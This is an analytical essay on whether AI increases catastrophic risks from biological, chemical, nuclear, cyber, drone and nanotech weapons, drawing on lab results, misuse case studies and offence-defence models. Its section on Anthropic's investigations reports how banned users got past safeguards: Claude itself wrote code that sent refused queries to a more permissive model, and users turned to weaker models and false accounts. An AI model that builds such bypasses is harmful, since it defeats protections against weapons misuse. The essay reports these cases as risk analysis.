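Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people can already engineer a virus, and trials of beginners provide almost no evidence of how much AI helps these people. If AI doubled the chance that an attempt by one of them succeeds, expected harm would rise by as much as if there were another 89,000 people with the same skills and motives. AI could also help a well-funded laboratory make something worse than anyone can make now.

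Experts need different help from AI than beginners do. A trained virologist already knows how to keep cells alive, but she may need more time, expertise in a field she never studied, or a way to tell which of many possible designs is worth making.

### Chatbots and design tools

A chatbot learns mostly from text. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the training data include scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions, so the model learns biology along with other subjects. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as the sequences and shapes of known proteins. Proteins are folded chains of amino acids, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can stick to and therefore what it does. Some tools predict the shape from the sequence. With others, a scientist specifies a shape or a target and the tool proposes proteins to match.

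These tools predict a protein's shape much better than its function. *ProCyon* (Queen, Calef and Zitnik, 2024) described predicting shape as significantly advanced, but predicting what a protein does in a living thing as an open challenge. The tools have since grown, and Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) describes a release that includes a map of 6.8 billion proteins. Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, says its system can compress years of protein research into hours or days.

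A design tool mainly helps people who already have a laboratory, because its designs are of no use to anyone who can't make and test them. If one design in a thousand works, a laboratory must make and test about a thousand for each success. If a tool raises the share to one in ten, the laboratory needs only about ten, and a project that would have taken years might take weeks.

General models can now operate the specialised tools, which blurs the line between the two kinds of system. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, with the filters for dangerous biology turned off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model excelled at running protein-design projects on a computer and at reproducing biological AI tools that other researchers had published. A biologist who can't program can now ask a chatbot to do this work, which used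 to require a specialist, but she still needs a laboratory.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known demonstration that a design tool can be used for harm comes from chemistry. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to look for new drugs and normally had it avoid toxic molecules. To see what would happen, they asked it for toxic ones instead. They published the results with two arms-control specialists in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022), warning other scientists in their field that ordinary drug-discovery software could be misused.

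According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, AI drug-discovery software took less than six hours to list about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many potentially toxic substances that were new. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, found it surreal how closely this resembled his company's normal work. It is an unusually clear case of dual use, since the researchers changed only what they asked the software to find.

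But the researchers didn't make any of the molecules on the list, so the toxicity of the new ones was a prediction. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some basis, but some of the other molecules may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make.

A shortage of poisons didn't hold back attackers such as Aum Shinrikyo, either. A state with good chemists could make more use of such a list than Aum could, but states discovered extremely lethal compounds in the mid-twentieth century without AI. And since chemicals don't copy themselves, a longer list of poisons doesn't much increase the maximum harm a chemical attack could cause.

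### Proteins from a general-purpose model

In 2022, designing molecules required a specialised program. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 received the shapes of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (about 11 per cent) bound to their targets.

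Every target had at least one success, but the successes were spread unevenly. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the work, reports that 18 of the 35 bound to one target and only one bound to the hardest. Specialised tools turned the model's shapes into amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory, so the experiment didn't show a general model doing the whole job.

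For comparison, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that the researchers who introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. The two figures come from different experiments, so they don't show which system is better. GPT-6.2 did much better in a second experiment, where it redesigned the parts of antibody fragments that bind to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. That task is easier because it starts with a molecule that already works.

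OpenAI's strongest internal model also beat RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark, where 43.7 per cent of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. Benchmarks like this deserve less weight than the laboratory results. When OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it said such tests are often of limited value because it's unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in practice.

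A general-purpose OpenAI model can now do protein design work that recently required purpose-built software, and scientists can describe what they want in ordinary language. This will probably bring protein design to many more laboratories. A design is many steps away from causing harm, and whether wider access makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how hard those steps are.

Even for a medicine, binding is an early test. oaoage notes that later tests check whether the protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. A protein that binds to something in the body isn't necessarily poisonous, and it isn't contagious. Contagion depends on many parts of an organism working together inside a host and then passing to another host, and models that have difficulty predicting the function of one protein are not close to predicting contagion reliably.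 Someone with a harmful design would still have to make it and test whether it worked as predicted. They would then face all the difficulties that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in turning a biological agent into a weapon.

A covert programme also can't learn from other laboratories' trials and failures, as a drug company can. States can do far more of their own testing than individuals can, which is another reason to expect design tools to widen the gap between them.

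### What Anthropic's investigators found

Tests of what a model can do reveal little about who wants to use it and for what. Some of the best evidence on that comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research and six of conventional weapons work. Anthropic picked cases that were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample of AI misuse.

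The users in the biology cases were working scientists, and several had state support. All of them had got around rules that bar people in certain countries from using Claude.

In May 2026, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more harmful, though such work can also contribute to vaccines and treatments. The application gave the impression that civilians were doing the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate, although the filter had blocked every related exchange.

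The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions. They banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days. When Claude would refuse a question, the platform now sent it to another company's more permissive model. Claude had written much of the code for this, because the operator presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit papers about it. "Blocked" here means that one company's model refused one set of requests, which had some value but didn't stop the project.

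Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how an animal virus with pandemic potential adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used older, weaker models, which helped with data analysis, planning and writing. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited, and much smaller than a stronger model would have given.

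The filters did little in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filter let it through because the project was about weakening a virus, but a scientist who knows what weakens a virus also knows what to preserve. Two other researchers were redesigning toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic had built its filter mainly to keep beginners away from known weapons, and neither researcher was a beginner or working on a known weapon.

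### What the cases can't reveal about intent

Anthropic doesn't accuse any of these scientists of meaning harm. Despite its more alarming headline, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure what the researchers were trying to do.

Some of the behaviour looks suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the molecules' identities vague in progress reports to a national research programme. Somebody in a weapons programme might do this, but scientists also hide details from rivals, and companies hide them before filing a patent. Using false accounts is also ambiguous, because a cancer researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service would have to do the same.

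Even scientists who speak frankly might not be able to say whether their research is for weapons. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them its purpose. If the same is true anywhere today, the scientists putting questions to an AI don't know the purpose of their work either.

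How commonly scientists use AI for ordinary work also matters. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scientists everywhere use AI to write grant applications and analyse data, so some who work on dangerous viruses will too.

The research would be risky even if the scientists meant no harm. If AI halves the time that planning takes, a laboratory may run ten risky experiments a year instead of five, which would roughly double its yearly chance of an accident.

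### The missile engineers

Intent is much clearer in the weapons cases. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

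Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, the group's members asked Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. But by the time it banned them, they had built their own simulation software, which runs without Claude, so they could still use it after the ban.

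A guided rocket is far from a global catastrophe, but the case is relevant to uplift because a shortage of good engineers limits many weapons programmes, and this group tried to fill that gap with software anyone can rent. In the other development cases, people in China and Russia worked on naval defences, drones and electronic warfare. Anthropic says that the people in all these development cases already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware. AI did some of their work, but they knew what to ask it and were able to apply its answers.

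### Where is the lone amateur?

In Anthropic's biology and weapons cases, the biologists had salaried laboratory jobs and dealt with grant committees, and the missile builders worked as a team and had a rocket. None of them resembles the lone attacker Bill Joy feared, someone like Ted Kaczynski with a molecular biology kit. The cases fit Nouri and Chyba's 2008 chapter much better, because it didn't treat the individual as the main problem.

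Lone amateurs may exist without appearing in Anthropic's case studies. Its investigators see only people who use Claude, and a careful amateur working alone could download an open-weight model and leave no trace with any company. A careless one would probably ask for something so obviously dangerous that a filter would stop him at once, leaving little to study. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people, and says that it chose to report the ambiguous cases. The selection therefore favours trained people with plausible reasons for what they do.

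The cases are better evidence that skilled people find AI worth some trouble to get than that it lets them do things they otherwise couldn't. Users created false identities, paid resellers and came back after bans. As far as anyone can tell, AI mostly saved them time. Writing a grant application in an hour is fast, but an experienced scientist could have written the same one without AI. None of the five biology cases includes a result that the researchers clearly could not have reached by themselves. Anthropic similarly concludes that the cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat for which Claude would be responsible.

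Speed can still increase the most that scientists and states can do if time is what limits them. The Soviet plant in Kazakhstan needed five years to get a weapon into production. If a modern state could do it in one, it could try five designs in the same period. But much of the Soviet delay came from moving practical skill between teams, and Anthropic's investigators found nothing to suggest that AI has made this transfer much faster.

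### Known weapons and novel ones

Developers have tried to base their rules for releasing models on the distinction between beginners and experts. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which it explains in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly distinguishes helping novices with known threats from helping experts with new ones.

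Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as having reached the lower threshold. It has not yet judged that any model has crossed the higher one, CB-2, but it has become less confident. Tests of its 2025 models had clearly shown that they couldn't give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in 2026, it called the judgement "much less clear" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can evidently help a state considerably and still fall short of CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes, so judgements from before and after the update may not be strictly comparable.

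In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The company sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations that want to use Mythos for biomedical research must apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This vetting should stop most impostors, but it would be much less useful against someone like the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, who would probably have passed it.

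*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's test for CB-2. Experts had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on harmless stand-ins for a weapons project. One scenario was about viruses that infect only bacteria, and the other was about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

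If the graders are right, the work took two days instead of fifteen, but it wasn't very good. No report has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas. Scientists with rare expertise are valuable largely because they don't make those mistakes, so the results are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't yet replace them.

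Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic never says what result would have changed it. Each model does a bit better than the one before, and each time the company decides that the improvement isn't enough. He thinks somebody will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in capability, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance.

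Simple arithmetic supports his worry. Suppose a project has four independent parts, and a model succeeds at three of them 90 per cent of the time but at the fourth only 1 per cent of the time. Its average score is 68 per cent, and it completes the whole project in 0.7 per cent of attempts. If a new model, or a better way of using the old one, raises the fourth part to 50 per cent, the average score rises to 80 per cent, which looks like ordinary progress. But the model now completes the project in 36 per cent of attempts, fifty times as often. Testers would predict this jump only if they already knew which part was limiting the completion rate.

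## Do nuclear, cyber, drone and nanotechnology risks follow the same pattern?

These risks don't follow the same pattern, because attackers face different obstacles in each case. An attacker may lack knowledge, materials, equipment or an organisation that can put them to use. AI makes knowledge easier to get and can do some of an organisation's work, but it can't supply materials such as uranium. Its effect therefore depends on which of these the attacker lacks.

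### Nuclear weapons and the limits of knowledge

In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists, who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on nuclear weapons, to design a bomb from published information. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The public literature has grown a great deal since then, but knowledge has not been enough to spread nuclear weapons widely. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, an institute that tracks the world's arsenals, lists only nine nuclear-armed states, and nobody has found good evidence that a group outside a government has ever had a nuclear weapon.

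This is the main counterexample to Joy's fear about the spread of dangerous knowledge. It shows that such knowledge can circulate for decades without many people obtaining the weapon, as long as something else needed to build it stays scarce. It doesn't refute what he said about genetics, since he had made an exception for weapons that need rare materials.

Fissile material has stayed scarce. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 20 states with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, down from 40 in 2005. *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (Roecker, 2025) puts the number at 22. On either count, roughly half the countries that had the material in 2005 have since got rid of it, while the internet has made the physics of nuclear weapons easier to find.

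The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found, however, that states control almost all of the expertise as well as the weapons and materials. Building a bomb takes practical skill that a design on paper doesn't provide, so the need for tacit knowledge may have protected the world here too, and we can't tell from the record how much protection the lack of material would have given by itself. The Academies conclude that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped them or lost control of what it had.

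Roecker warns that AI could help an adversary learn more quickly how to build a crude nuclear device. This would make almost no difference to a group without nuclear material, but it might matter a good deal to a group that had obtained some, because lack of knowledge would then be its main obstacle. Guarding the material therefore becomes more important, and Roecker thinks governments are doing it less well. An index kept by his organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recently showed security getting worse for the first time in the countries with the most to protect. More than two dozen countries without nuclear power plants are considering them, and some advanced reactor designs use plutonium fuels. Roecker also mentions a now-disbanded American group that wanted nuclear weapons to hasten the collapse of civilization, so at least a few people have the motive that Bostrom worries about.

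Some warnings about nuclear terrorism concern dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. UN News (2026) quotes Mauro Miedico, who directs the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, as saying that the threat "has never been so high". He cites terrorists who recruit AI specialists and use drones, and thinks they might deliver a dirty bomb. The material for a dirty bomb is easier to get than that for a nuclear weapon, but the National Academies judge the risk to lives to be dramatically lower. A dirty bomb could cause panic and large economic losses, but the harm would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

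### Cyberattacks have the lowest barrier

Cyberattacks come much closer to what Joy described. An attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which billions of people have, and a working attack program can be copied for free. Most people mainly lacked the skill, and AI can supply much of it.

The clearest sign is the number of flaws people are finding in software. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which counted them, thinks researchers found most of them with AI's help. Microsoft used to announce about 100 flaws a month. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that it announced 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

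Each of these flaws was in the software before anyone recorded it, so the count reflects how hard people are looking, and many of them want to fix what they find. The harm depends on how many flaws attackers use. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites VulnCheck's figure of 1,363 flaws used by attackers in the year so far, about 1.4 per cent of the total, and says that this share has stayed stable. Attackers had used one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release.

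If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4 per cent while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Other counts differ on the size of the rise. Researchers at Talos, a unit of the technology company Cisco, found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent, while published flaws rose by 105 per cent. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation grew by almost 100 per cent. The organisations use different lists and periods, which probably explains much of the gap.

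The percentage of published flaws that are exploited may be misleading, and the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately does not calculate it. More organisations can now issue official identification numbers for vulnerabilities, which raises the number published for reasons unrelated to attackers. The percentage could therefore stay the same while the danger increases. The counts of exploited flaws are the better guide, and their increases ranged from a third to a doubling.

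Attackers have also become faster. Cornelißen reports that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But defenders and researchers seem to have gained more than attackers by then. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was for now helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

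### Two records in sixteen days

Encryption is a clearer example of how AI affects a bottleneck. Much of the internet relies on RSA, a method that is secure only while nobody can find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to get a very large published number. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor a set of challenge numbers. The record, an 829-bit number, had stood since 2020.

The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a number of about 862 bits with help from graphics processors and AI agents (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number, using Claude, according to his *RSA-896* (2026). Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors.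 The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 30 years.

The method, the processors and much of the software for both records already existed, and neither record needed new mathematics. But programmers skilled enough to put these pieces together apparently had too little time, and AI agents relieved that shortage.

By the usual formula for the best publicly known method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit number, which a large organisation could manage. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common key length today, takes something like 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, or about a trillion GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) therefore describes RSA-2048 as still out of reach for ordinary computers. Better programming can't close a gap of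 that size. A better mathematical method could, so this protection depends on nobody finding one, and an AI might.

### From costly to catastrophic

A lower barrier to cyberattacks supports only the weak form of the claim about technology. The strong form requires that a cyberattack could kill millions of people, and there is little evidence for that.

The most expensive cyberattack so far was probably NotPetya. Russian military intelligence released this malicious software against Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. The American government put the damage at about 10 billion dollars. Bostrom and Cirkovic's economic threshold for a global catastrophe is a thousand times as high. Nobody has shown that any cyberattack killed large numbers of people.

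NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine, the property that frightened Joy most, and spread far beyond its target. But the shipping company Maersk, one of its main victims, reinstalled some 45,000 computers in about ten days. Computers, unlike people, can be restored from backups, so a computer virus can infect as much of the world as a biological one and still do much less lasting harm.

A cyberattack could become a global catastrophe if it cut off something people need to survive, over a very wide area, and they died before engineers could restore it. Real cases have been much milder. In December 2015 attackers cut the electricity of about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.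 This was an accident, not an attack, but it shows how widely one failure can spread when many organisations depend on the same software. Most affected organisations were working again within days.

A much longer failure may still be possible. An attacker who wanted lasting damage would try to prevent repairs, unlike someone who releases a faulty update by accident. The attacker would also have to disable many different systems at once and keep them down while thousands of engineers worked to restore them. AI agents might help with disabling the systems, because they can work on many targets in parallel.

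The other route is for a cyberattack to lead to the use of a more destructive weapon. If a country's computers came under attack during a crisis, its leaders might believe an enemy was trying to disable their nuclear forces.

### Drones and many local harms

Small drones are cheap, and factories can make them in enormous numbers. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examined whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which it defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. It concluded that this was unlikely in the near future.

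For part of their argument, they cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposes that a small autonomous drone costs 100 dollars and that half of these drones hit someone. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones and cost 40 million dollars, including an allowance for delivery. At the same rate, 10 million casualties would take 20 million drones, whereas only about five million consumer drones were bought worldwide in 2020.

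Maas and colleagues also relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone built more than a million drones in 2024, most of them probably far smaller and cheaper than the aircraft the forecasters had in mind. Production is therefore a weaker limit than it seemed.

But in Ukraine, where two armies use drones on this scale, drones have killed and wounded a great many people and changed how soldiers fight without causing anything like a sudden global catastrophe. A drone usually attacks one target and is then used up, so the harm grows roughly in line with the number of drones. Someone must also bring them within range of their targets. A pathogen that spreads from person to person, by contrast, can keep causing harm after the first release without anyone making more of it. To cause comparable harm with drones, an attacker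 would have to organise millions of separate local attacks in many countries.

A state might be able to organise that, but the states with the most industry mostly have nuclear weapons already. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could do it or hide the preparations. A drone could carry a more destructive weapon, but then the hardest step for the attacker would be getting that weapon.

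AI does ease one constraint on large drone attacks, the need for trained pilots. Launching 10,000 drones takes 10,000 trained people if each drone needs its own operator, but a handful of people might be enough if software can find and follow targets. Roecker expects that a limited number of adversaries may soon be able to control a large group of drones. Small organisations could then carry out attacks that once needed an army, and the damage could be serious even if it fell well short of a catastrophe. In 2019 at least 20 drones and several cruise missiles struck a Saudi oil facility and halted half the country's oil production. Roecker attributes the attack to the Houthi movement in Yemen, which claimed it, although the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran.

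Turchin has expressed different levels of worry about drones. Maas and colleagues cite his view that swarms would become a catastrophic risk only if more advanced AI arrived late, drones became extremely cheap (he suggested below one dollar each), defences lagged behind, and armies chose to build swarms for attack. But when he posted his unfinished draft with Shovelain, he ranked war with billions of drones among the greatest dangers. Both views could be right, since a world with billions of attack drones would presumably have met most of those conditions, which the present world has not.

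### AI in nuclear command

Maas and colleagues are much more worried about AI's effect on nuclear weapons that already exist. The states that have these weapons have long had the material, the missiles and the organisation, so no bottleneck protects the world from them. SIPRI estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 of them on high alert. An American war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. Some climate scientists think that smoke from even 100 bombs dropped on cities could cool the planet and ruin harvests, putting as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, but others dispute the models.

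Leaders have chosen not to use nuclear weapons since 1945, and AI could affect that choice in several ways. The most obvious is by letting software take part in the decision to launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could launch Soviet missiles almost automatically, with a few people still involved. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues found that governments had little interest in fully automating the decision, and senior American officials said that a human would always be involved.

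AI could still raise the risk of nuclear war even if it had no role in launch decisions. It might speed up a war so much that leaders had only minutes to interpret a warning. It might fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, or fill the news with convincing falsehoods during a crisis. An attacker might use it to break into command systems. A state that believed, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's AI could find its hidden missiles might strike before it lost them.

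Some of these wars would begin because one side thought it could win by striking first, and others would begin by mistake. Maas and colleagues also describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other. This is the only scenario here in which a small group could matter a great deal, because it would cause states to use their weapons. Nobody knows whether a small group could do this, and the two states would have strong reasons to check before firing.

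A small change in how leaders make decisions could greatly increase the risk of nuclear war over time, even if the number of nuclear powers and the size of their arsenals stayed the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and that leaders wrongly act on one in a hundred. That would cause a nuclear war about once in a thousand years. If AI left leaders less time to think and they acted on one in twenty, there would be a nuclear war about once in two hundred years.

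AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false. Better software might have avoided the false alarm, or it might have made the error more convincing. Maas and colleagues present their six routes to nuclear war as hypothetical scenarios, and AI has not yet played a decisive role in any known nuclear crisis. I find the argument plausible mainly because the weapons already exist, they are on alert, and people have nearly used them by mistake before.

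### The machines that never came

The self-replicating molecular machines that Joy and Bostrom feared around 2000 have not appeared. Nobody knew how to build one, which was a more basic obstacle than a shortage of material or skill. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody ever would. He said a machine that assembled things atom by atom would need "fingers" made of atoms, which would be too fat for the work and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers, and the two men never agreed. In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix argued that molecular factories wouldn't need to contain anything that could copy itself uncontrollably, so even a successful industry might never produce the runaway replicators known as grey goo.

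Joy's claim about knowledge fits nanotechnology best. If someone discovered how to build a molecular factory that could copy itself, the discovery alone might well be enough to spread the technology. But nobody yet knows how to build one. An AI that only teaches what people already know can't supply that knowledge, though one that does original research might. Eisele mentions a mathematical proof that a research version of Claude found in 2026. However, mathematics can be done entirely on a computer, while nanotechnology would require a long series of physical experiments, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in nanotechnology.

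The absence of such machines so far should lower our estimate of the danger, but not to zero. Suppose someone in 2000 thought the machines were equally likely to be feasible or infeasible, and that if they were feasible, there was an 80 per cent chance of seeing one by now. Having seen none, that person should now put the chance that they are feasible at one in six.

Authors usually add a technology to a list of future dangers because it would be terrible if it worked, and it then tends to stay there even if it fails to arrive for a long time. These lists would be more useful if they separated existing weapons, technologies that someone has partly demonstrated, and technologies that are still only theoretical. They should also include what progress the author expects and by when, so that readers can tell when to lower their estimate of the risk. Lists from the 2000s also missed some dangers,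 such as an AI that could coach a beginner in biology, so a technology's absence from today's lists is little reassurance.

The table compares the technologies, with biology included for reference. The last column lists past harm, which is a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

| Technology | Main bottleneck | AI's effect on it | Harm shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, for groups without them | Fissile material, and the skill to use it | Little, unless a group already has the material | None by such groups |
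| Nuclear weapons, for states that have them | None; restraint and reliable warnings prevent their use | Could weaken or improve decisions in a crisis | At least 214,000 deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Cyberattacks | Skill and time to find and exploit flaws | Relieves it directly | About 10 billion dollars from the costliest attack; no mass deaths |
| Drones | Production, delivery and pilots | Reduces the need for pilots | Heavy casualties in wars; costly attacks on single sites |
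| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Nobody knows how to build it | None so far; might help with research | None |
| Biological weapons | Disputed: practical skill, organisation or motive | Much better written advice; unclear effect in the laboratory | Five deaths in the 2001 letters; at least 66 in the Sverdlovsk leak |

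## What could offset the danger, and at what cost?

New technology helps defenders as well as attackers. Biologists who can build a virus can also build a vaccine, and a program that finds flaws in a bank's software is as useful to the bank as to a thief. The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attack or defence cheaper and more effective relative to the other. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio. If an attacker must spend 3 million dollars to defeat a defender who has spent 1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, which favours the defender.

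Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies rarely change the balance between offense and defense much. The evidence includes a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend even though weapons have changed greatly. O'Keefe objects, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city than to protect one, yet nobody has used them in war since 1945, largely because governments feared the consequences.

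### When more effort favours the defender

A single ratio can also mislead because the balance may shift as both sides spend more, even without new inventions. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little because an invader can go round it, so doubling its length doubles the cost but makes it far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might well have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

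They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10, then on average one of the attacker's 10 is already closed and nine still work. The attacker's total first rises and then falls as both sides get better at searching:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
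|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

An AI system that helps attackers and defenders equally in finding software flaws would give attackers the advantage at first and defenders the advantage later. The shift may come sooner if both sides use similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws. It may never come if programmers and AI, which now writes a great deal of code, add new flaws faster than anyone can find the old ones.

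The result applies only to conflicts in which a defender can protect any given point with enough effort and can eventually protect them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions and that missile defence probably doesn't. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

In the software model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody must confirm the report and write and test a fix, and then users must install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

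The ledger shows about 4 per cent of the flaws as fixed. If the defender in the model found 90 flaws but fixed only 4 per cent of them, an attacker who also found 90 could use about 87 of them instead of nine. The real situation is probably better. The ledger is a snapshot, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating it. They have also had little time to deal with the latest reports, and attackers don't automatically learn of a flaw that someone has reported privately.

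Even so, the bottleneck for defenders seems to have moved from finding software flaws to fixing them. Many maintainers are volunteers who don't have extra time to handle a few thousand more reports. AI can also write fixes, so the backlog may be temporary. If it isn't, paying maintainers might protect people more than building better tools for finding flaws.

### Detection, masks and vaccines

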